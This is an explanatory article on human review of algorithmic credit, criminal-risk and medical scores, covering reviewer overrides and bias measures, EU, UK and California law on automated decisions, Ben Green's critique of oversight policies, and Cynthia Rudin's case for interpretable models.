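# Human review of algorithmic decisions: whether it requires interpretable models, and whether it reduces or adds bias

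## Background: how people review an algorithm's decisions

Banks, courts, welfare agencies and employers use statistical models to score how likely a borrower is to repay, a defendant is to miss a court date, or a child is to come to harm. In human review of algorithmic decisions, a person considers the score and can accept, change or reject the model's recommendation before a decision is made. Policymakers and vendors rely heavily on this review. In 2015, for example, Northpointe, the company that developed the criminal risk score COMPAS, advised that staff should use their professional judgment and "override the computed risk as appropriate". *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) includes many similar assurances. People disagree about whether reviewers have to understand the model for review to work, and about whether their changes make outcomes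 fairer or less fair.

### From application to decision

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a personal loan. The bank takes data from her application form and from a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's borrowing. It then computes a score in three lines:

- 20 points for each full year in her current job, up to 100
- 40 points if she owns her home
- 100 points minus the percentage of her credit limit that she is using

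A loan applicant has held her job for four years (80 points), rents her home (0), and is using 90% of her credit limit, according to her credit report (10). Her score of 90 is below the bank's threshold of 120, so the recommendation is to decline. A reviewer at the bank opens her file, which holds the score, the recommendation and her documents, and makes the final decision. A reviewer who approves the loan anyway overrides the recommendation.

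The numbers are invented, but the form is standard. FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of a US bank supervisor's examination manual whose text dates from 2007, describes application scoring as a sum of points for things like length of employment, time at the current address, home ownership and income. A custom scorecard typically has eight to ten variables, according to FDIC's *Fair Lending Implications* (2005). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In this example, the 90 is a prediction about repayment, while "decline" also depends on a threshold that somebody at the bank chose.

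Lending to companies works the same way. *Managers versus Machines* (Harding and Vasconcelos, 2022) studied 37,449 ratings that a large US commercial bank gave to 4,414 business customers between 2010 and 2018. A scorecard produced a preliminary rating from 1 (low risk) to 15. A manager considered it with the rest of the file and set a final rating, which the bank used to approve or refuse the loan. Managers frequently changed the preliminary rating, more often towards higher risk than lower. The changes were sometimes large, and a few loans went from 7 to 13.

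### Where a person can intervene

A reviewer can first intervene before there is any score, by correcting the model's inputs. Say the applicant owes $1,800 on a card with a $5,000 limit, and so is using 36% of it, but the card company never reported the limit. The FDIC manual warns that a scoring model may then substitute the highest balance on record. If hers is $2,000, her apparent use is 90%. Correcting that input raises her points on the third line from 10 to 64 and brings her total to 144, comfortably above the threshold. The reviewer can do this without disagreeing with the model. Researchers can easily miss such corrections when they count overrides. At the bank that Harding and Vasconcelos studied, managers could replace a company's balance-sheet figures with the bank's, such as its own valuation of real estate. That changed the preliminary rating itself, and the data did not record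 the change.

An override changes the decision in one case without changing the inputs or the model. Its effect on discrimination depends on its direction. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a lender who sees a warning whenever the model's prediction is uncertain. If the lender approves an applicant whom the model rated a poor risk, the override may help people from groups on which the bank has little data, since the lender can supply context that the model lacks. If the lender refuses an applicant whom the model rated a good risk, human review has led to a refusal that the model alone would not have made. The paper considers this the most troubling case for discrimination.

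Moving the threshold changes many decisions at once. Lowering it from 120 to 85 would approve this applicant and everyone else who scored between 85 and 119, without altering anyone's score. Banks set the threshold according to how much risk they are willing to take. Some card lenders use two scores with a threshold for each, which leaves a grey area of applicants who pass one and fail the other. For these applicants, the manual recommends tracking loss rates for each combination of scores and adjusting the thresholds accordingly.

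The bank could go further and change the model, by dropping the line about home ownership or re-estimating all the points from newer loans. Finally, the applicant can appeal. She is the person most likely to know that her card has a $5,000 limit, and an appeal is the only intervention she can start herself.

Different people usually hold these powers. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of oversight. In real-time oversight, someone halts or overrides single outputs. In systemic oversight, designers recalibrate or retrain the system after watching it over many cases. In compliance oversight, officers enforce legal and contractual rules. A loan reviewer normally does real-time oversight and can at most alert the people who do the other two. Gaube and colleagues also say that an overseer can intervene only with enough control to act and enough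 understanding to recognise when action is needed, but it is harder to determine how much understanding is enough.

### What a reviewer can know about the model

The three-line score is an interpretable model because a person can follow the whole calculation and redo it on paper. Another model might take in several years of transactions from the applicant's bank account, amounting to thousands of numbers, and combine them through an even larger number of internal quantities. A model with too many inputs or internal quantities for anyone to inspect one by one is high-dimensional, and it is opaque to a human reader. Secrecy can also make a model opaque, even if its formula is short. The FDIC manual lists as a disadvantage of credit bureau scores that their details are mostly confidential.

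A reviewer who faces an opaque model may receive a post-hoc explanation, which a second method produces after the model has given its output. One common method fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour on cases close to the one under review. The formula might show, for example, that card use counted most against the applicant. This explanation only describes the model's calculation and may be inaccurate, whereas the three-line score would show the reviewer the calculation itself.

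The literature uses "interpretability" and "explainability" loosely. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) treats simple models and post-hoc explanations as two ways to reach the same goal, and says researchers have no agreed way to define or measure that goal. MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability* (2025) uses "explainability" for the ability to give people meaningful reasons for a decision, and "interpretability" for the narrower matter of how inputs influence outputs.

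A reviewer may want to know how the model works in general, which the three lines explain completely. She may also want to know why this applicant scored 90, and the answer is that card use of 90% earned only 10 of the 100 points on the third line. If she wants to know whether the score is wrong, the card statement settles it by showing a $5,000 limit. The formula doesn't help much with that question, because the arithmetic is correct. A reviewer with that statement would also have good reason to distrust the high-dimensional model's output, if that model used the same credit report, even without knowing how it combined its inputs.

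Understanding the calculation might still help her notice a mistake. If she can see that a single figure led to the rejection, she knows which figure to check. To test whether people use a visible calculation this way, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured three things separately: how well people could guess a model's output, how closely they followed the model when doing so benefited them, and whether they corrected it when it made a large mistake.

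"Wrong" can also mean that the forecast failed even though every input was correct. This kind of error is much harder to study, because the bank finds out only later whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. Even for approved loans, there can be little data on defaults. Harding and Vasconcelos had only 359, which is partly why they modelled what managers did without judging whether the managers' decisions were better than the scorecard's.

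### What counts as bias

In discussions of review, "bias" can mean either a reviewer's prejudice or a pattern in the results. Of the two, researchers can measure the pattern, and they have several ways to do it.

Disparity is the unadjusted difference between groups, in percentage points, in how often a decision goes against them. Error rates compare decisions with what happened or would have happened. For example, they can measure how often the bank refuses people who would have repaid, or what share of its refusals were mistakes. Unwarranted disparity is the difference that remains between people of different groups who have the same true outcome or the same risk.

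The table below shows invented figures for two groups of 100 applicants. The reviewers accept all the recommendations for group A and override some of those for group B.

| | Group A | Group B, as recommended | Group B, after overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay / would default | 80 / 20 | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 |
| Refusals among those who would repay | 8 (10%) | 6 (10%) | 3 (5%) |
| Refusals among those who would default | 15 (75%) | 30 (75%) | 20 (50%) |
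| All refusals | 23 | 36 | 23 |
| Share of refusals that were mistakes | 35% | 17% | 13% |

Under the algorithm's recommendations, the refusal rate is 13 percentage points higher in group B because a larger share of that group would default. The unwarranted disparity is zero, since people who would repay have the same 10% chance of refusal in either group, and people who would default have the same 75% chance. The measure in the last row shows a disparity against group A, where a refusal is about twice as likely to be a mistake.

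Now the reviewers approve 13 of the 36 people in group B whom the model would have refused: 3 who will repay and 10 who will default. Both groups end up with 23 refusals, so that disparity is gone. But applicants in group A are now more likely to be refused than applicants in group B with the same true outcome, by 5 points among repayers and 25 among defaulters. Weighting those gaps by the shares of repayers (70%) and defaulters (30%) among all 200 applicants gives 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 25 = 11 points of unwarranted disparity against group A. The overrides therefore removed bias if it is measured by total refusals, but created it if it is measured by unwarranted disparity.

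More careful overrides could not have avoided the conflict. Suppose that in both groups, someone who would repay has probability r of being refused and someone who would default has probability d. Group A's refusal rate is then 0.8r + 0.2d and group B's is 0.6r + 0.4d. These are equal only if r = d, which means that people who would repay are as likely to be refused as people who would default.

Researchers studying real applicants usually can't tell whether those a lender refused would have repaid, so they often compare people with the same observed risk. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) did this with confidential US data. In 2018 and 2019, lenders refused about 18% of Black mortgage applicants, more than twice the rate for White applicants. Software that does not use race had already recommended whether to approve these applications, but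 lenders did not always follow it. The gap in refusal rates between Black and White applicants fell to 2 percentage points after Bhutta and colleagues controlled for the software's recommendation, credit score, debt payments relative to income, loan size relative to the home's value and other risk factors. With the same controls, the gap with White applicants was about 1 point for both Hispanic and Asian applicants.

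Even the remaining 2-point gap is open to argument. The study gives evidence that lenders were also reacting to risk factors missing from the data, such as applicants' cash reserves. If so, the gap overstates unequal treatment by lenders. But differences in credit scores and debt may partly result from discrimination elsewhere, such as in the labour market, as the study acknowledges. A measure that compares people at equal risk doesn't capture that discrimination.

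### How reviewers depart from good judgment, and what they know

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A reviewer shows automation bias if they see the $5,000 limit on the card statement in the file and still decline because the score was 90.

The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion. For example, a reviewer who remembers a borrower who scored well and then defaulted might from then on trust his own impression over the score, even though the score has the better record. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite studies in which people resisted leaving decisions entirely to algorithms but could accept algorithmic aids if they were first allowed to review and modify the predictions.

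Selective adherence combines the two. The reviewer follows recommendations that fit what he already believes about a group and rejects those that don't. He might accept every recommendation to decline applicants from an ethnic minority he thinks unreliable, but look for reasons to overturn the same recommendation for everyone else. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) gives a related example of a loan manager who is unjustifiably lenient towards applicants of his own racial group. It considers an algorithm that learns this from his past decisions and lowers its scores for that group to offset his leniency.

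Overall totals can look ordinary despite such a pattern. *Bounds for rating override rates* (Tasche, 2012) describes how most banks track how often staff override the ratings of corporate borrowers and act when the rate passes a preset bound. But a manager who overrides one case in ten has the same rate whether the overrides are spread evenly or all go to one group. Under the FDIC manual, bank management should also review how overrides perform, which is more informative, though refused applicants again have no performance to review.

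Overrides are hard to judge from outside because the reviewer may have private information, meaning facts about a case that the model lacks. The managers in the commercial bank could consider the quality of a borrower's leadership team, which the scorecard did not use. An override on such grounds may be what the bank wants from its reviewers, or it may reflect a prejudice about who looks like a good leader, and the file often looks the same in both cases. Harding and Vasconcelos found that some of the variation in adjustments depended on which manager handled the loan, which is hard to attribute entirely to differences between borrowers. They also found that machine learning methods could reproduce the final ratings with more than 95% accuracy from the bank's records, including soft information. This suggests the managers relied on little that the bank had not recorded, but it doesn't show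 whether they used the information well.

### Two separate questions

Human review raises two questions that people often answer together. The first is whether reviewers must be able to understand the model in order to correct it, and the second is whether their corrections make outcomes fairer or less fair. In 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of experts whether effective oversight reduces the need for explainability, and 77% disagreed, many arguing that an overseer without explanations can only rubber-stamp. That is an opinion about the first question, and it would not settle the second even if it were correct. A loan reviewer who knows all three lines of the score can still override it only for applicants who remind her of herself. Another reviewer may not know how a high-dimensional model reached its output, but can notice the missing credit limit,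 call the card company and correct the case.

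## What the law requires of human reviewers and of explanations

Two European Union laws contain some of the most detailed rules on human review. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives rights to people whose data an organisation processes. The AI Act of 2024 places duties on organisations that build or use certain AI systems. Roughly speaking, the GDPR covers what a loan applicant can demand from the bank, and the AI Act covers what the bank's reviewer must be able to do.

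### When a score is already a decision

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people have the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as one example. A bank may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant has explicitly consented. When the bank relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least allow the applicant to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

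Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank whose staff sign off every refusal could claim that it doesn't apply. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) summarises the 2018 guidelines on this from European data protection authorities. Human involvement is meaningful if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision, and otherwise it is a "token gesture". This test is hard to apply to a reviewer who has the authority to override any score, and perhaps the competence, but has two minutes per file and has never overridden one.

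The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered another way to avoid Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that sells lenders scores for how likely people are to repay. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that the lenders made the decisions.

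The CJEU (2023) ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a significant effect. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to cover calculating a probability, and no one disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, a form of automated processing. The effect was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan almost every time the score was low. The judges were also concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the lender generally could not explain it.

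A bank can't always avoid Article 22 by putting a person at the end of the process. Corrêa and colleagues take the ruling to mean that human involvement must be significant and capable of influencing the outcome. That goes a little further than the judgment. The Court asked how strongly the lender relies on the score, but it did not say how strong that reliance must be or what a reviewer has to do. Override records would presumably be good evidence of reliance, since a bank that departs from one low score in three relies less on the scores than a bank that never does. It is less clear how the ruling applies to a bank that scores its own applicants, because the Court was concerned with a score that one company passes to another.

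### What the applicant can find out

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person who faces an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in a case that began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When the customer asked for the logic, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The Vienna court hearing her case noted that this information showed very good credit, although the operator had refused her because her credit was too poor.

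An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the company should give her the data it held on her, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert thought the company should also list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer.

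In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a customer has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this standard, because an ordinary person could not use either. But a company cannot refuse to explain on the ground that its calculation is complicated. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

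For the applicant with 90 points in the earlier example, the bank could say that she would have passed if she had been using 60% of her credit limit or less. She could compare that with her card statement and discover the mistake in her credit report. The bank could write the same kind of sentence about a high-dimensional model by changing the figure for card use and running the model again, without anyone having to follow the calculation. But she would learn much less about the thousands of other inputs, any of which could also be wrong. The Court treated checking the data as a separate matter, for which she can use her general right under Article 15 to see the data the bank holds on her.

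Trade secrets can limit this right but don't remove it. The CJEU held that a company claiming secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests in that case. The CJEU also found that an Austrian rule was incompatible with the GDPR because it normally denied access whenever access would compromise a trade secret.

These explanations are for the affected person. Article 15 gives the bank's reviewer no right to information, and neither ruling settles what information the reviewer needs.

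### The reviewer's abilities under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act directly addresses human review of "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness, select job applicants or help decide who receives public benefits. The category excludes credit ratings of companies, like those that Harding and Vasconcelos studied. The provider, meaning the organisation that develops or sells the system, must supply it in a form that lets the people overseeing it do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

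Reviewers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and detect anomalies. One limitation of the loan score is missing card limits.

The Act names automation bias and requires providers to enable reviewers to stay aware of it. A provider can warn reviewers about this bias, but they may still show it.

Human reviewers must be able to interpret the output correctly, using any interpretation tools available. For example, a reviewer would misread a score of 90 by taking it to mean a 90% chance of repayment when the score is not a probability.

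Reviewers must be able to decide in any particular case not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or halt it with a stop button or something similar. Halting makes more sense for a machine that runs continuously than for a credit-scoring model, where it would mean taking the model out of use. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

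Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Corrêa and colleagues point out that the Act does not guarantee these people enough time, without which their review may be merely symbolic. They also criticise the division of labour, in which the provider decides on the technical measures for oversight but often doesn't know where or on whom the deployer will use the system. The Act does not oblige the two to cooperate. For example, a deployer can't have reviewers form their own view before they see the recommendation if the provider's software displays it as soon as a file opens.

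Article 86 of the AI Act gives affected people a right to an explanation from the deployer. It covers most of the Act's listed high-risk uses, where a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even when a person made the final decision. Thorough human review can therefore take a decision out of Article 22, and the applicant may then lose the rights that come with it.

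### What the 2026 amendments changed

Articles 14 and 26 of the original AI Act would have applied to credit, hiring and benefits from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. They adopted the AI part on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the European Commission's original proposal for the delay did not change. It is unclear how much people can use Article 86 before the rules on high-risk systems apply.

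In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR to let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, described this as a move away from a general ban on fully automated decisions. The change has not passed. The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, seems to have dropped the idea from its first compromise draft, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

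The governments announced their negotiating position on the data protection changes on 21 October 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks can start only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. In mid-November, *Digitaler Omnibus*, the German news site netzpolitik.org's page on the package, still listed the GDPR changes as planned, so Article 22 keeps its original wording for now.

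### The UK and California

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was the product of profiling. This resembles the CJEU's question about how strongly a lender relies on a score, but the consequences are milder because a UK company may fully automate most significant decisions if it informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity data. Parliament left "meaningful" undefined and let ministers make regulations about it.

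California's privacy regulator has come closer to defining human review. Its rules on automated decision-making took effect on 1 January 2026, though businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To fall outside them, a business needs a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A reviewer who understands the score but sees nothing else would probably not qualify.

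A narrower California law, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, has been fully in force since January 2025. Health insurers may use AI when they assess whether treatment is medically necessary, but only a physician or another licensed health professional may refuse treatment as medically unnecessary, after considering the patient's history and circumstances. The professional must be competent in the clinical question but does not need to know how the software works.

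### Whether the law demands an interpretable model

None of these rules requires a bank to use an interpretable model. Article 13 of the AI Act comes closest, requiring high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Interpreting an output takes less knowledge than following the calculation. A reviewer can know that a score of 90 means a high risk of default, and that the score is unreliable for people with short credit histories, without knowing how the model calculates it.

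The drafters also seem to have expected opaque models. Article 14 refers to "interpretation tools and methods", which would include post-hoc explanations. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to describe the system's ability to supply information that explains its output, but only "where applicable".

One could read Article 14 as requiring reviewers to understand how the system normally reaches its results, since a person who has to detect anomalies may need to know this. Corrêa and colleagues cite Veale and Edwards (2018) for the view that effective oversight under the GDPR requires a deep understanding of algorithms and their potential biases. But this is a claim about what makes review effective, and a bank could reject it and still comply with the text.

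The CJEU has gone further for software that screens airline passengers for possible links to terrorism and serious crime. EU law requires the authorities to set the screening criteria in advance, and in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) the Court ruled out self-learning systems that could change the criteria or their weights without human review. One reason was that if officers could not find out why the program had flagged a passenger, the passenger might be unable to challenge the result effectively. The Court also required clear and precise rules to guide the officers who review each match, as Corrêa and colleagues note. The ban on self-learning systems rests partly on the wording of the passenger data law, so it doesn't automatically apply to lending or hiring.

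### Ben Green's criticism and a reply

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, by the American technology policy researcher Ben Green, surveys 41 policies. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, others emphasise that staff may depart from the algorithm, and others require meaningful human input. Green argues that all of them rely on abilities that people mostly lack. In his view, reviewers follow bad recommendations and override good ones, and explanations do little to help.

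His other objection is that such a policy lets an agency answer complaints about an inaccurate or biased model by pointing to the employee who has the final say, and lets the vendor blame the same employee when something goes wrong. Human review then gives legitimacy to algorithms that the agency should not have adopted. Northpointe's advice about overriding COMPAS scores shows how easily a vendor can shift responsibility to the employee.

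Corrêa and colleagues apply some of Green's points to the AI Act. The Act's drafters considered only the benefits of transparency, although people may take the fact that a system gives an explanation as a sign that it is competent, and trust it more even when it is malfunctioning. A deeper problem is that the law expects people to check the work of software that organisations buy because it is better than people at finding patterns in enormous amounts of data.

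Green would place the burden on the institution instead of the individual reviewer. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and present evidence that its proposed form of human review works. For instance, a benefits agency might test its caseworkers on old files containing known errors before using the model on live claims. An agency could adopt the algorithm only after the public had reviewed the justification and approved it through a democratic process. The proposal seems harder to apply to a private bank, which has no obvious equivalent of democratic approval.

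Corrêa and colleagues accept much of the evidence against human oversight but still defend it as a way to achieve fairness. The first of their three reasons is that reviewers can counteract a system's bias. They write that the extra safeguard "still seems preferable", at least from a regulator's point of view, but they offer no evidence that it makes outcomes fairer. The European Commission has run an experiment on this question.

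Their argument from accountability is stronger because it would hold even if reviewers caught few errors. An algorithm can't compensate anyone, and the threat of liability doesn't deter it, so somebody else has to answer for the decision. But making a reviewer answer for an error they had no realistic chance of noticing is the blame-shifting that Green describes. Corrêa and colleagues see this danger, and call the appointed overseer the last and weakest link in the chain. They would hold the deployer accountable for specifying and testing the reviewer's tasks.

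They also argue that people bring empathy to a decision. A teacher who talks to a failing student may learn of an undiagnosed learning disability or of siblings who need care at home, and can then extend a deadline. This is probably the best reply to Green, because much of his evidence is about whether people can correct an algorithm's predictions, whereas the teacher adds private information that the algorithm never had. But the same discretion also allows a teacher to be more understanding with some students than with others.

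Green's recommendations partly overlap with those of Corrêa and colleagues, who want deployers to test oversight tasks before assigning them, give reviewers enough time, and train them in how people react to automation. The two proposals differ on what should happen when a test shows that reviewers can't do the job. Under Green's, the agency could not use that review to justify adopting the algorithm. Corrêa and colleagues take the AI Act's requirement as given and look for ways to improve the review.

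## Two views on whether reviewers need an interpretable model

A bank can comply with the AI Act using either a credit model that its reviewers can follow or one that they can't. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that organisations should use them for decisions such as bail, loans and medical treatment, instead of attaching post-hoc explanations to opaque models. The opposing view is that a model should be judged by how it performs in tests, and that a reviewer can know when to rely on it without following its calculation.

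In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) think interpretable models are probably unnecessary for advertising, or where a person can check the result afterwards, such as when software outlines the chambers of the heart on a scan. A loan reviewer can also change the result, but she can't tell by looking at an applicant whether he will repay.

### Rudin's objections to explaining an opaque model

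A post-hoc explanation of a whole model is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin points out that the imitation can't be perfect. If it were, the bank could discard the original and use the explanation, which would be an interpretable model. So the two must sometimes differ, and the reviewer doesn't know whether they differ in the case in front of her. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and Rudin concludes that the reviewer can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

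That conclusion seems too strong. A reviewer could reasonably use a hint that is right nine times out of ten to decide which document to check first, as long as she doesn't treat it as the reason for the decision. The argument also doesn't apply to the CJEU's suggestion of telling applicants what change in their data would have altered the result, since such a statement can be exactly true of an opaque model. Rudin's separate objection to such statements is that several changes might each reverse a refusal, and the bank doesn't know which is easiest for this applicant. Paying off $5,000 of debt may be easier for one person than finding a job that pays $500 a week more, and harder for another.

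An explanation can also match a model's output and still give the wrong reasons for it. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores, using people's age, criminal history, sex and race. Race had a statistically significant weight in the formula, so ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, reply that the formula assumed a straight-line effect of age, whereas the effect in COMPAS seems to be more complicated. Allowing for this, they find no evidence that race enters the score separately. Outsiders cannot check directly, because the COMPAS formula is secret. Even if Rudin and Carlson are right, a score that never uses race can still produce a racial disparity, for instance through criminal history.

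Rudin also objects that adding an explanation to an opaque model gives its developers two models to troubleshoot. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports such an error with LIME, which explains one case at a time with a simple formula. LIME's software stores its result under more than one key, and reading the first, which looks like the obvious choice, reverses every effect. The researchers caught the mistake during development and now check for it automatically. A bank that missed it would tell its reviewers that heavy card use had counted in the applicant's favour.

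Reviewers also have to combine the score with facts the model lacks. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who could see the formula would notice the omission, but she could also learn of it from one sentence in the instructions. The formula helps more when she decides how much the seriousness of the crime should change the estimate. If she knows that two earlier arrests add one point, she can compare the seriousness of the crime with that.

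Rudin's last objection concerns mistakes in the inputs. Staff enter more than 130 items for COMPAS by hand. If they got each item wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 73% of forms would contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130). The 1% rate is Rudin's assumption, not a measured rate, and many mistakes would not change the decision. But Rudin and Carlson mention cases in which a wrong entry led to a denial of parole, and such entries are hard to find because the formula is secret.

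Rudin's alternative to COMPAS has three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, it is about as accurate as COMPAS. Staff need to enter only age, sex and the number of prior offences, so at the same error rate about 3% of forms would contain a mistake.

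This arithmetic supports short models rather than interpretable models in general. According to Rudin, COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it. Staff would still type in more than 130 items, though, and make just as many mistakes. Publication would only help people work out which mistakes mattered. A short model also has a weakness, because each input carries more weight. If a clerk records four prior offences for a 30-year-old instead of three, the prediction changes from no arrest to arrest.

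### Building a model that people can follow

The three rules look like something a judge might have jotted down, but an algorithm called CORELS chose them. It searches for the list of rules that minimises

(share of past cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of complexity. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS uses mathematical results to discard most of them unseen. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

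An algorithm can build a points score in much the same way. It gives each factor a whole number of points between −10 and 10, and a person's score is the sum of the points for the factors that apply. The algorithm chooses the points that best fit past outcomes, with a penalty for each factor that gets nonzero points, so most candidate factors drop out. Requiring whole numbers makes the problem much harder to solve. An analyst could instead round the weights of a logistic regression, the standard weighted sum for yes-or-no outcomes, but the result tends to be less accurate.

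An additive model uses curves in place of fixed points. In the three-line loan score from the background section, every extra percentage point of card use costs one point. An additive model might find that card use hardly matters below 30% and matters a great deal above 80%. It learns one such curve for each input, and its output is the sum

f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₚ(xₚ)

where gⱼ is the curve for input j. Many recent comparisons use a version called the explainable boosting machine. As *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes, its explanation of an individual prediction is exact, because it consists of the terms in the sum. Specialists can also look at the curves and object to them, as doctors did with a pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk.

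Rudin and Carlson reproduce a points score, 2HELPS2B, that estimates whether a patient in intensive care will soon have a seizure. It uses a recording of the brain's electrical activity and one item of medical history. Brief rhythmic discharges on the recording count for two points. Five other items, including epileptiform discharges and an earlier seizure, count for one point each.

| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
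|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of seizure | under 5% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

Suppose a patient has three points, one each for epileptiform discharges, fast or sharp activity on top of another pattern, and an earlier seizure. The neurologist has spoken to the family and knows that the earlier episode was a faint. She can remove that point in a few seconds without software, which lowers the risk from 50.0% to 26.9%.

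The neurologist learned from the family that the entry was wrong, and she could see from the score how much it had counted. With an opaque model that used hundreds of measurements, she might not have known that the earlier seizure was one of them, and she couldn't have worked out its effect in her head. But she could have learned both from a screen that listed the inputs and let her change one and rerun the model.

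### Whether an interpretable model costs accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models make many more mistakes than opaque ones, at least for tables in which each column means something by itself, such as age or income. Her advice would be hard to accept if they did. In 2018 she wrote that she had not yet seen a high-stakes application that needed an opaque model.

Her explanation relies on the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's film about witnesses who give conflicting accounts of the same event. Breiman believed that accurate models generally had to be complex, but Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman's observation that many good models exist undermines this belief.

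The argument starts from noise, meaning that people with identical inputs can have different outcomes. Two borrowers may have the same income, debts and history, but one loses her job and defaults. A very flexible model will fit chance events like this in the old data and do worse on new applicants. The analyst therefore has to use simpler models, and a larger share of these perform about equally well. Simple functions can also often approximate complicated ones closely. If the set of good models is large and varied, it probably contains one that a person can follow.

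This is a good reason to look for an interpretable model, but it doesn't guarantee that an accurate one exists for a given dataset or that anyone can find it. Rudin's examples from credit are encouraging. In 2001 Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, reported that all his models with 27 to 36 characteristics performed equally well on test data. His scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman dismissed this as an exception. In 2018 the same company, now called FICO, ran a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model of credit default and then explain it. A team that included Rudin submitted an additive model instead and won one of the prizes. According to Rudin, the interpretable and opaque models in the competition performed equally well.

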